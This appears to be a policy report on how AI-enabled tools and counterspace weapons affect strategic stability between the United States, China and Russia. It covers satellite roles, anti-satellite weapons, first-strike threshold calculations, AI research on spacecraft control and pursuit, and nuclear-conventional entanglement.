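# Artificial intelligence, conflict in space and strategic stability between the major powers

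## Satellites, weapons against them, and the meaning of strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more arms. The idea developed during the Cold War around missiles, bombers and submarines, but satellites now matter too. The United States, China and Russia use them to detect missile launches, pass orders to nuclear forces and fight conventional wars, and each can attack the others' satellites. Armed forces have also begun to use AI-enabled tools (software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) to track objects in orbit, read images, steer spacecraft and advise commanders. The fear is that the combination of AI and vulnerable satellites makes a war between these powers more likely. Assessing that risk requires knowing what the satellites do, how an enemy might attack them and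 what people mean by "stability", since they define it differently.

### What military satellites do

A satellite's altitude largely determines what it can do. In low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 km, a satellite circles the planet in roughly 90 minutes to two hours. It is close enough to take sharp pictures, but any one place stays in view for only minutes, so a military that wants to follow a ship or a mobile missile launcher needs many satellites. Most imaging satellites fly in this orbit, some with cameras and some with radar, which works at night and through cloud. The U.S. Space Force, in its *Space Threat Fact Sheet* of July 2026, counted 1,506 Chinese payloads in orbit, and more than 510 satellites whose sensors help the Chinese military find American ships and aircraft. Anyone can check the launches, but how much the Chinese military uses each satellite is the Space Force's own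 judgement, and the service has an interest in defending its budget.

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, fly much higher, at around 20,000 km. A receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Guided weapons rely on these signals, and so do communications networks that need exact time.

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above one point on the equator and continuously sees about a third of the globe. This suits communications relays and missile warning. Infrared sensors on warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, well before a ground radar can see the missile over the horizon. Geostationary satellites see the far north poorly, so the United States and Russia also use elongated orbits that keep satellites over the northern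 hemisphere for longer. Some warning and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes an attack on them hard to interpret.

Communications are also moving to low orbit, in constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites. According to the Space Force, China had launched 368 satellites for two such networks by June 2026. Losing one satellite from a constellation hardly matters, but losing a geostationary warning satellite can, because a military may own only a handful of them.

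All satellites are vulnerable because they follow paths that anyone with a good radar or telescope can predict, and they carry only a little fuel for getting out of the way. Higher orbits offer some protection, since a missile from the ground can reach low orbit in minutes but needs hours to climb to geostationary height.

### Ways of attacking a satellite

A counterspace weapon is any means of destroying, damaging, blinding, jamming or taking over a satellite, its links or its ground stations. *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (Samson and Brett, 2026), the Secure World Foundation's survey of public information, sorts these weapons into five groups: missiles launched from the ground, weapons already in orbit, electronic warfare, directed energy and cyber attack. A nuclear explosion in orbit is best treated separately because its effects are so different. Whether an attack leaves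 debris and whether the attacker can undo it matter more for stability than how the weapon works.

| Weapon | Debris | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | Hundreds or thousands of trackable pieces | No |
| Satellite against satellite | Much if it rams or shoots, little if it jams or tows | Depends on the means |
| Laser | None, unless it breaks up the structure | Dazzling is, a burnt-out sensor is not |
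| Jamming | None | Yes, it ends when the transmitter stops |
| Cyber attack | None directly | Often, unless the owner loses control for good |
| Nuclear explosion in orbit | Some, plus many dead satellites that cannot dodge | No |

The best-known anti-satellite weapon is the missile launched from the ground. A rocket lifts a small homing vehicle into the satellite's path, and the two collide at several kilometres a second. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites this way. In 2007 China hit an old weather satellite about 850 km up and scattered more than 3,000 trackable fragments at a height where the air is too thin to bring them down quickly. The United States hit a failed reconnaissance satellite in 2008, and India hit a test satellite in 2019. Both targets were below 300 km, and nearly all the pieces have since burned up. Russia's test of November 2021 against a dead Soviet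 satellite made about 1,500 trackable pieces and, as the Space Force notes, endangered the crews of the International Space Station and China's own station. Samson and Brett count 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all four countries' counterspace tests, 2,773 of them still in orbit.

A weapon already in orbit works by getting close to its target. TWZ's *Space Force Chief “Enamored By Systems That Deny, Disrupt, And Degrade” Satellites* lists what such a craft might use: a jammer, a directed-energy weapon, a robotic arm, a chemical spray, small projectiles, or its own mass in a deliberate collision. Harmless spacecraft need much of the same equipment. *Space security governance* (Raju, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI, gives the example of an arm built to remove debris, which could equally disable a rival's satellite. In 2022 a Chinese satellite, SJ-21,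 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way to a higher orbit. The tow was useful, but it also proved that China can take hold of a satellite and move it. A close approach, meaning a deliberate manoeuvre that brings one satellite near another, is therefore inherently ambiguous.

Lasers on the ground can dazzle a satellite's camera as it passes overhead or, with more power, ruin it. According to the Space Force, Russia began giving its Peresvet laser to five divisions of its nuclear missile force in 2018, to prevent satellites from observing the missiles' movements. Counterspace weapons are therefore not necessarily destabilising, since this one is meant to protect a second-strike force, that is, nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate.

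Jamming drowns a satellite's signal in noise, either near the receivers on the ground or at the satellite itself, while spoofing replaces the true signal with a false one. A cyber attack targets the software, the links or the ground stations. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network but left the satellite unharmed. Samson and Brett found only non-destructive counterspace weapons like these in use in active conflicts, though thirteen countries are now developing counterspace weapons of some kind.

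A nuclear explosion in orbit damages satellites through radiation, since there is no air to carry a blast. X-rays damage satellites in direct view, and electrons from the explosion stay trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, where they degrade the electronics of every satellite that passes through them. The United States learned this in 1962, when it set off a 1.4-megaton device 400 km above the Pacific and several satellites failed over the following months. The effects cannot be limited to one country's satellites, so the attacker would lose its own along with the enemy's. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

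### Who has what in late 2026

The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals of anti-satellite weapons, which range from jammers to missiles and lasers, according to a Secure World Foundation survey reported by Breaking Defense (2026). The survey covers information up to the end of February 2026, and much has become public since then.

According to the Space Force, China has developed the missile it tested in 2007 into an operational system for attacking satellites in low orbit. American intelligence thinks China probably also wants a weapon that can reach geostationary orbit, but the evidence, a 2013 launch that peaked at 30,000 km, is only suggestive. China also has several ground-based lasers, and its military exercises regularly include jammers. In late October 2026, it fired a weapon from a satellite. *New Details On China’s Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman,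 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three anonymous sources, that China had tried to shoot down a missile launched from Earth, with an unclear result. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed on 5 December that China had used a weapon from space and said that a launch from the ground had served to mask it. It is therefore uncertain whether the ground-launched missile was the target or a cover for the test.

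Russia has the Nudol missile, which it used in 2021, and the Peresvet lasers. The Space Force also says that Russia put probable prototypes of orbital weapons into low orbit in five of the years since 2017, with most of the prototypes on paths that matched those of American national security satellites.

The United States was deploying three kinds of electronic jammer in February, according to The Washington Times (2026). On 14 September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, told a conference that the Space Force "now has on-orbit space control weapons". *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (Smith, 2026) called this the first such statement by a public official. Meink said afterwards that the wording was "very well thought out" (Albon, *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, 2026), but he did not say what the weapons are or how many exist. On 5 December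 he confirmed that the United States tests weapons in space, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

American interest in weapons against satellites has grown quickly. In March 2025 General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, said he liked weapons that disrupt without destroying, and said of the methods he saw rivals developing that "we're not pursuing all of those yet". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that General Stephen Whiting of US Space Command told an army symposium in August 2026 that his forces need destructive weapons as well as jammers. He also said that one of his two top priorities for 2029 to 2033 is the means to counter large constellations in low orbit.

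The most alarming claim, made by the United States, is that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which could threaten every satellite in orbit. American officials describe the threat in different ways. Saltzman (2026), at the Space Symposium, included "threats of nuclear-capable anti-satellite weapons on-orbit" in what the Space Force faces today, while the Space Force wrote in July only of a weapon under development and published no evidence. Russia denies the claim. 凤凰网's *“美国已在太空测试武器”，俄方发出强烈警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, quotes the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, who rejected Western reports of a planned launch of a nuclear-armed spacecraft in early December. In her view, Washington spreads such stories to excuse its own programmes. An outsider cannot settle the matter from what either government has published, but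 the claim is serious enough to plan for.

### Does the American disclosure deter?

The argument for disclosing such weapons is that they cannot deter an adversary that does not know about them. According to TWZ, Whiting had asked in August for a "credible, acknowledged" means of damaging or destroying enemy spacecraft. After Meink's speech, General Douglas Schiess, the new head of the Space Force, said that Russian and Chinese advances had led to the disclosure (Novelly, 2026, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*). The service said that its aim is deterrence (Dinner, 2026, *US Space Force says it operates weapons in orbit*).

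This argument has a gap, though, because deterrence depends on a threat the opponent can understand, and Meink acknowledged the weapons without identifying them. A Chinese planner now knows that there are weapons in space, but not which Chinese satellites they can reach or what would prompt their use. That uncertainty may make the planner cautious, but it may equally lead the planner to assume the worst.

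Beijing's public reply followed the second line. The Straits Times' *China warns US space weapons could fuel arms race* (2026) quotes a Chinese military analyst, Song Zhongping, who said that other countries "may be forced to respond". The state news agency Xinhua had warned the week before of a "security dilemma", in which one side arms for safety, the other sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. Russia made a similar complaint, according to ynet's *US reveals it has deployed weapons in space* (2026). Experts interviewed for *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (Novelly, 2026) expected that China and Russia might now act more openly. *The space war conversation has dramatically changed* (Demarest, 2026) quotes Thomas González Roberts of Georgia Tech, who saw evidence for those who say an arms race is under way. He also saw a chance that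 candour would help negotiations if it led to clearer doctrine and to openness on both sides.

China fired its weapon from orbit six weeks later, but the dates do not support reading this as the predicted response. Altman's article includes a photograph of Shiyan-33, the satellite said to have launched the weapon, taken in orbit on 23 August, three weeks before Meink spoke. China must have built the weapon long before. The disclosure might have affected the timing, but a government that wanted to send a message would hardly have hidden the test behind another launch. Paparo nonetheless professed surprise at its "brazenness", a description that AsiaOne's *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026) used in its headline. The American weapons, which were in orbit by mid-September, did not deter this test, but there is no evidence on whether they would deter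 an attack.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability has two parts: crisis stability, which means there is little pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which means there is little pressure to build more or better weapons in peacetime. Strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a country that doubles its force of hidden missiles may set off an arms race, but it may also make both sides less likely to strike first in a crisis, because neither can hope to disarm the other.

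Missile defence from orbit can weaken both arms-race stability and crisis stability. Golden Dome, the system President Trump ordered in January 2025, is meant to include interceptors in space and protect the whole United States against Chinese and Russian missiles. Earlier defences were aimed at missiles from North Korea and Iran. A country with such a shield could in theory strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and use the interceptors to stop the few that remain. The enemy therefore has more reason to build missiles and, in a crisis, to launch them early. Interceptors can also attack satellites, which follow more predictable paths than missiles.

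Raju notes that many experts doubt space-based interceptors would work, and cost estimates run from $161 billion to $542 billion. Golden Dome still affects the arms race, because a cautious rival plans for the case in which the shield works. A Russian official has already declared that Golden Dome ends the prospect of strategic arms reductions. Raju cautions that the growth of Chinese and Russian nuclear forces cannot be attributed to the project, because both countries were modernising them anyway. She is more confident that it makes arms control harder and gives others a reason to copy it. The Chinese test, if it was of an interceptor, fits that pattern.

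### When striking first pays

A small calculation can make the idea of crisis stability more exact. A leader must choose between striking now and waiting. Let *W* be the value of waiting if peace holds, *F* the value of striking first, *S* the value of being struck first, and *p* the probability the leader assigns to the other side being about to strike.

A leader who strikes gets *F*. A leader who waits gets *S* with probability *p* and *W* with probability 1 − *p*, which comes to *pS* + (1 − *p*)*W* on average. Striking first pays when

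*F* > *pS* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

Moving the terms around gives *p*(*W* − *S*) > *W* − *F*, and since peace is better than being struck, one may divide by *W* − *S*:

*p* > (*W* − *F*) / (*W* − *S*).

The right-hand side is the first-strike threshold. Its numerator is what the leader loses by attacking when the other side was not going to attack. The denominator is that same loss plus *F* − *S*, the advantage of striking first if the other side was going to attack. The greater this advantage, the less certain the leader needs to be of an attack before striking first.

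If peace is valued at *W* = 0, striking first at *F* = −40 and being struck first at *S* = −100, the threshold for striking is 40/100, or 0.4, so a leader who thinks an attack 30 per cent likely should wait. If being struck first becomes twice as bad (*S* = −200), perhaps because the attack would blind the warning satellites and cut the links to the nuclear forces, the threshold falls to 40/200, or 0.2. The same leader, with the same 30 per cent estimate, should then strike, even though neither side has become more aggressive and there is no new evidence of an attack.

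If both sides have second-strike forces that no attack can destroy, striking first is nearly as ruinous as being struck. With *F* = −95 and *S* = −100, the threshold is 0.95. This is the classic argument for hidden submarines. If waiting looks harmful, for example because the leader expects to lose territory without a fight, *W* might be −20. With the original *F* and *S*, the threshold is then 20/80, or 0.25.

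The numbers are invented, and no general staff has real ones. A larger fault is that the formula treats *p* as a fact about the world, when it depends on what the other side believes, and the other side is making the same calculation. Suppose both governments have a threshold of 0.4. A satellite fails, and one government raises its estimate of an attack to 0.3. That is too low to strike, but it puts its missiles on alert as a precaution. The other government sees the alert and raises its own estimate from 0.1 to 0.45. That exceeds its threshold, so it strikes, starting a war that neither side wanted.

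The calculation also offers only two choices. Real leaders can disperse their forces, call the other side, or jam a satellite for an hour. A limited attack in space falls far short of a nuclear first strike, and its main danger may be its effect on the other side's *p*. The calculation assumes one calm decision-maker and ignores time pressure. A leader with three minutes rather than thirty may have to act on the current estimate instead of looking for better evidence.

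AI could affect several of these points. A tool that misclassifies an inspection as an attack raises *p*, and one that correctly identifies a malfunction lowers it. If better image analysis let one side find the other's mobile missiles, the attacker would lose less by striking first and the victim would lose more by being struck, so *F* would rise for one and *S* would fall for the other. Both changes lower a threshold. Faster software might give leaders more time to think, or less time if it speeds up the attack. The formula does not show which effect would be larger.

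### What Washington and Beijing mean by the phrase

Governments use "strategic stability" more loosely than this, and that has mattered in diplomacy since May 2026, when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and both sides announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two official accounts and finds that the two sides meant different things by the phrase.

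Liu writes that in Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rival powers. The White House account of the summit tied it mostly to commerce, and called a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement. The Chinese account was political. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said stability means keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and its path of development, and honouring the three joint communiqués on which the relationship rests. Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet did not mention, is central to this version, and Xi warned that mishandling it could lead to conflict.

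Neither account is about first strikes. Liu's comparison covers neither satellites nor the two countries' own nuclear arsenals. Beijing also uses a phrase closer to the technical sense, "global strategic stability". This was the title of its joint statement with Russia in May 2025, when the two countries condemned Golden Dome. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman used the phrase again in September 2026, when he urged Washington to stop its military build-up in space.

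An American arms sale to Taiwan would breach stability as Wang described it, even if it did not change any first-strike threshold. A new weapon in orbit, however, could lower those thresholds without affecting anything that either government listed in May.

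## What AI does in military space operations

In space operations, "artificial intelligence" covers software ranging from programs that find ships in satellite images to neural networks that point a spacecraft. Whether a given tool could raise or lower the threshold for a first strike depends on what it does and how well it works outside a laboratory.

### Learned software, fixed automation and autonomy

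AI-enabled tools learn their behaviour from data, and often nobody can state the rule that the finished software follows. The way they learn depends on the tool. To build an image classifier, engineers collect thousands of pictures that people have labelled "ship" or "no ship", and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. To build a learned controller, they usually use reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word.

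Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote. An operator might program a satellite to fire its thrusters whenever the computed chance of a collision exceeds one in 10,000. The satellite reacts without human help, but it has learned nothing, and an engineer can predict what it will do by reading the rule.

Autonomy means that a system acts without a person approving each action. Both written rules and learned software can be autonomous:

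| | A person approves the action | The system acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | A program computes a collision risk and an operator decides whether to move | A satellite dodges when the risk passes a set threshold |
| Learned from data | A classifier marks a possible missile launcher and an analyst checks the picture | A neural network points a satellite |

Many people use "AI" more broadly. *Visionary Versus Reactionary* (Bratu and Azcárate Ortega, 2025), a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, counts expert systems, which apply rules written by humans, as AI. One of its milestones is Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched in 1998, which it calls the first experimental fully autonomous spacecraft. The spacecraft's planning software reasoned from models that engineers had written, so the probe was autonomous but not AI-enabled in the narrower sense.

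The narrower sense is more useful for judging risk because written rules and learned tools fail differently. A written rule fails when its author overlooked something, and investigators can usually find the faulty line of code. A learned tool can also fail because a situation is unlike its training data, in which case the code may contain no faulty line.

Real systems often combine learned software with conventional methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers and found learned software in many roles, from direct control to suggesting a starting point for a conventional optimiser. They warn that any improvement from such a combination should be credited to the whole system, not just the learned part.

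### Seven uses and how far each has got

Militaries rarely disclose what software they run, so most public evidence comes from universities and companies. A tool publicly known only from simulations may be further along in secret military programs.

Analyzing imagery is the most mature use of AI in military space operations. The United States has used machine learning for this since Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and later extended to satellite images. China has the same motive to automate, since its more than 510 sensing satellites must produce far more data than analysts can examine. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega cite a 2023 report on WonderJourney, a Chinese satellite with AI on board. The main weakness of image classifiers is that changes too small for a person to see can cause them to misidentify what is in a picture. An enemy could exploit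 this to hide a launcher or raise a false alarm, which would matter most if the classifier were looking for missile launches.

In space tracking, machine-learning software can flag unexpected manoeuvres by comparing a satellite's movements with its past behaviour. It can also pick out debris in radar data, although the work Bratu and Azcárate Ortega cite for this is a feasibility study. The European Space Agency is developing a machine-learning system that would advise on collision avoidance and might eventually send commands directly to satellites.

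Machine learning is well suited to detecting faults and jamming because normal data are plentiful. A satellite constantly reports its temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds, and software trained on healthy readings can detect when a part is starting to fail. Slingshot, an American company, applies AI to degraded GPS signals that many partner satellites pick up, aiming to map interference worldwide in nearly real time.

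Planning manoeuvres near another satellite requires specialist engineers to turn a general aim into a safe path. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a plain-language command into a partial mission specification and conventional software computes the trajectory. In numerical experiments, the system recovered the exact specification 98 per cent of the time with the best language models. This figure measures how well the system interprets requests and does not show that a real spacecraft could fly the path safely with imperfect sensors.

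Managing many satellites means deciding which one photographs what, and when it sends the data down. In one simulation that Lu and colleagues describe, the best learned scheduler reached 68 per cent of a theoretical upper bound when requests clustered around cities, though that bound may be unattainable. They conclude that learned schedulers suit frequent, urgent decisions but are not generally better than well-tuned conventional methods. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, argues that constellations are becoming too large for human operators and that AI "will soon be able to help", which suggests that people and fixed automation still do most of this work.

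Language models can also advise staff. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) lists uses in satellite operations such as retrieving procedures, explaining anomalies and issuing commands that a human confirms, some of them only in simulation. In June 2025, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega wrote that generative AI (software that produces text or images) was so new that no one had yet explored using it to manage military space operations. The Pentagon was already trying it for command and decision support more generally.

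The best-documented use is steering spacecraft, and much of the research has links to governments. *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024) credits MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a Pentagon-funded research centre, with creating a simulated satellite-pursuit contest. The review by Lu and colleagues has a co-author at the Beijing Institute of Control Engineering, part of China's state space industry. These links show that governments are interested in the technology, but not that they have deployed it.

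The evidence of AI in military space operations is thinnest for Russia. Its probable weapon prototypes in orbit and China's towing of a dead satellite are not evidence of AI, because both are possible with conventional guidance.

### A learned controller on a real satellite

Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers. Only three report tests of reinforcement learning in orbit, and two of those describe the same experiment. Nearly all the other papers rely on simulation.

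*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann et al., 2025) describes the first successful test of a learned pointing controller on a satellite. The University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built the satellite, InnoCube, which weighs 4.2 kg and turns using three internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. Once a second, the controller, a neural network, uses measurements such as the pointing error, rotation rate and wheel speeds to set the torque on each wheel.

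The team trained the network entirely in simulation, randomly varying the satellite's mass distribution, the sensor noise and the magnetic disturbances so that the network would not depend on one exact model of the spacecraft. The last round of training alone took a billion one-second steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight, which is too long for anyone to train a controller like this by trial and error in orbit.

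On 17 December 2025, the network turned the satellite seven times in a row. A turn succeeded if the satellite came within 1° of its target on all three axes and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. All seven turns succeeded. The satellite's ordinary controller, which follows a fixed formula, had succeeded in three out of seven turns in the same test two days earlier.

This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller for a mission that only needed pointing to within 17°. With a tolerance of 1.8°, the ordinary controller would also have passed all seven times. The network also coped with faults missing from its training, which is better evidence in its favour. For example, the wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on. The simulator predicted the network's accuracy well but not its speed.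 The network took 44 to 96 seconds to settle on its target, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation.

A separate program monitored the satellite and would have switched the network off if the satellite had exceeded set limits, such as a maximum spin rate, but it never had to. Switching off was a safe response because InnoCube has solar panels on all its long sides and stays charged even while tumbling. A military satellite may have no such safe state. For example, a missile-warning satellite that stops pointing at the Earth can no longer warn its owner.

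The US Naval Research Laboratory ran the other experiment in orbit, using Astrobee, a small robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The American military has therefore at least tested learned control in space. According to Lu and colleagues, the robot's first attempt to return to its dock triggered a safety recovery, and the second, started by an operator, succeeded. Neither Astrobee nor InnoCube had to change its orbit or deal with an opponent.

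### Chasing another satellite in simulation

In a pursuit-evasion game, one spacecraft tries to approach another, for example to inspect or attack it, while the other tries to escape. Researchers have trained software for one-on-one pursuits in geostationary orbit and for swarms that chase other swarms, but Lu and colleagues list no flight tests. They also caution that the results hold only for the kinds of opponent and the team sizes in each study.

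Some of the simulated spacecraft are also unrealistically agile. In one study in the review, the pursuer can accelerate at 2.5 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the Earth's gravity. A three-tonne satellite would need 7,500 newtons of thrust to do that, but a large satellite's main engine typically produces about 500. A tactic that wins with such an engine may be useless to a real satellite, which accelerates slowly and must save fuel.

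The Lincoln Laboratory contest runs on Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly accurate orbital mechanics. In one scenario the player must reach a protected satellite while avoiding its guard. In another, the player chases a satellite that fires its engine at full thrust when the pursuer gets close. Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025), in *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, entered language models in the contest and came second. Their program wrote out the positions and velocities of both spacecraft as text, the model replied with a direction such as forward, left or up, and the program fired the thrusters accordingly. These are the average closest distances in the chase:

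| Pursuer | Average closest distance |
|---|---|
| Human player | 6 m |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 22 m |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained on 25 flight logs | 29 m |
| Simple autopilot that produced the logs | 36 m |
| Conventional predictive control | 48 m |
| Reinforcement learning | 2,346 m |

The human won easily. The last row is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because such training requires a game that can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and this one cannot. GPT-3.5 failed in more than a third of runs when its instructions contained no worked example, mostly because it did not issue a valid command. The trained LLaMA model took about 3.3 seconds to answer. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a spacecraft travels 33 metres in that time, which is more than the model's average miss distance. A pursuer that gets no closer than 20 or 30 metres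 could photograph or jam its target but not ram it.

Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. In the more recent *GUIDE*, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a written playbook of decision rules, which the system revised between runs using earlier results. In the same simulator, the model was consistently better at intercepting a satellite with this playbook than with fixed instructions. People can read the playbook, so the system is easier to inspect than an ordinary neural network, although the model may not always follow the rules.

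### Why space is a hard place for AI

Radiation is the most obvious difficulty. Charged particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory or slowly ruin a chip. Manufacturers make chips that resist radiation, but they are much slower than ordinary ones. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega write that the fast processors that advanced AI needs cannot yet tolerate enough radiation to work reliably in space.

Computing power is also scarce, because processors need electricity and give off heat that is hard to shed in a vacuum. InnoCube's processor runs at 40 MHz with 256 kilobytes of memory, but this is enough to run its 105-kilobyte neural network, which produces an answer in 38 milliseconds. LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model, has about eight billion parameters and takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 150,000 times as much as InnoCube's network. Small learned controllers can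 therefore run on very modest hardware in orbit, while large language models will mostly stay on the ground unless companies succeed in building orbital data centres.

Engineers also have few real attacks to learn from, apart from jamming, which is common. No country has destroyed another's satellite in war, and there are few known tests of anti-satellite missiles. Engineers must therefore use simulated attacks to train software to recognise real ones in orbit. The software learns what its designers imagine an attack looks like, and a real attacker would have good reason to do something different.

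Finally, satellites are often out of contact with the ground. InnoCube's contacts lasted about 12 minutes at most, and the team at first had to run its tests live during those passes. Relay satellites can fill the gaps, but an enemy may jam them. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that a weapon aimed at a low satellite may leave only minutes to respond, so waiting for orders from the ground could be disastrous. This supports autonomy, but not necessarily learned software, since a satellite can also dodge by following a written rule.

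Written rules have an advantage over learned controllers because engineers can sometimes prove that a conventional controller will remain stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports that a learned controller reached its targets in ground tests on satellite hardware, but notes that such methods cannot guarantee stability. Limits like InnoCube's partly address this problem, but they are harder to write for a pursuit, where the purpose may be to come dangerously close to another satellite.

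### UNIDIR's four scenarios

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega use four hypothetical cases to explore what might go wrong. In the first, software monitoring a disputed border mistakes an odd reflection, caused by unusual weather, for a large troop movement, and its alert sets off defensive preparations. In the second, a collision-avoidance system malfunctions and steers its satellite away from debris that posed no threat and into another satellite. In the third, interference with satellite navigation gives a reconnaissance drone false coordinates, and it crashes. In the fourth, a generative AI system produces false satellite positions. A military unit believes them and moves a key satellite, which cuts a link to an early-warning system and delays the detection of a real missile launch.

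The cases show how accidents could happen, not how likely they are, and not all of them depend on AI. False coordinates would also mislead an ordinary autopilot, and a written collision rule can send a satellite the wrong way. The first and fourth cases are better examples of AI risk, because misreading an unfamiliar picture and inventing plausible facts are typical failures of learned software. In both, an accident also requires people to act on the output without checking it.

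Bratu and Azcárate Ortega reported in June 2025 that governments had not explored AI and space security "in any detail" in multilateral debates. Governments had not treated AI as a concern in talks on preventing an arms race in space, and the UN's advisory body on AI had not linked AI to space. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega suggested that the UN working group on preventing an arms race in space take up the subject.

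## Satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional forces

Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same systems, so an attack on one force threatens the other. The main examples in space are missile-warning and communications satellites. These are part of nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use), but armies and navies also rely on them in conventional wars. A country that attacks them to win a conventional battle therefore also weakens its enemy's nuclear forces, even if it doesn't intend to.

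James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, argued in a 2018 article that such attacks could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended. The argument has four steps:

1. Warning and communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional operations.
2. A country that is losing a conventional war can gain by attacking them.
3. The victim cannot tell such an attack from preparation for a nuclear strike.
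4. The victim therefore takes steps that look like preparation for nuclear use, and the attacker reacts to those.

Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these attacks "incidental" because the attacker wants a conventional advantage and the damage to nuclear forces is a side effect.

### The same satellites in both kinds of war

There is good evidence that satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, at least for the United States. The first American warning satellites watched for Soviet intercontinental missiles. SBIRS, the infrared system that followed, can also detect the shorter-range missiles used in regional wars, according to *Orbital Vigilance* (Stone, 2022). It has only about ten satellites and sensors. Acton writes that cost-cutting after the Cold War left American nuclear command and control with fewer backups. He thinks Russia and China probably also rely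 increasingly on shared systems, but too little is public to say how many backups they have.

Nuclear and conventional forces can become entangled without anyone planning it. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, who give a Russian view in *Entanglement*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that Russia bases the two together for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter conventional attacks with the threat of nuclear escalation.

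Some analysts think entanglement makes war less likely. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, point out that weapons with both roles give an attacker more targets to destroy, which makes a disarming strike harder. Their example is China's large force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles that can carry either kind of warhead. The argument is weaker for warning satellites because there are so few of them. Shared systems can also make an attacker hesitate. Burdette (2025) notes that the large radars that reportedly guided China's 2007 anti-satellite test are also part of its nuclear warning system. American commanders might avoid attacking them for fear of escalation.

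### Whether a losing side would attack them

Warning satellites help a defender shoot down conventional missiles by showing when and where they were launched. A country whose missiles are failing to get through therefore has a reason to blind the satellites. According to *Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus* (Raju and Wan, 2024), the Pentagon worries that China might do this in a regional war. Acton writes that China, Russia and the United States are all developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command and warning systems.

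Burdette gives reasons to think the attacker would gain less than many analysts fear. He examined how American forces would fight a Chinese invasion of Taiwan if they lost some of their satellites. Submarines can find and sink ships without satellites, and he cites a 2017 RAND estimate that two submarine patrols in the Taiwan Strait could destroy five transports a day. At that rate, China would lose half of its 78 military transports in eight days. Burdette acknowledges that China's forces have improved a great deal since that estimate.

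Burdette also finds that China would struggle to reach high orbits quickly. It probably has no operational missile that can reach them, and an attacking satellite may need days to get into position unless it is already near the target. China also has its own satellites to protect from debris, so he expects it to prefer jamming and dazzling.

These findings weaken the case for a large campaign against satellites in general. But Burdette's study excludes missile warning, and a temporary attack on two or three warning satellites during a missile barrage would avoid most of the difficulties he describes. A government facing defeat might try it even with a modest chance of success.

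### What governments have said they would do

American and Russian leaders have both warned that an attack on warning or command systems could bring a nuclear response. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on "warning and attack assessment capabilities" among the non-nuclear attacks it considered strategic. The 2022 review gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring "all forms of strategic attack" but did not define the term. In June 2025, Raju and Grego wrote in *The Space–Nuclear Nexus in European Security* that it was unclear how the Trump administration would change this policy. Acton called the 2018 threat disproportionate and warned that an adversary might dismiss it as bluster.

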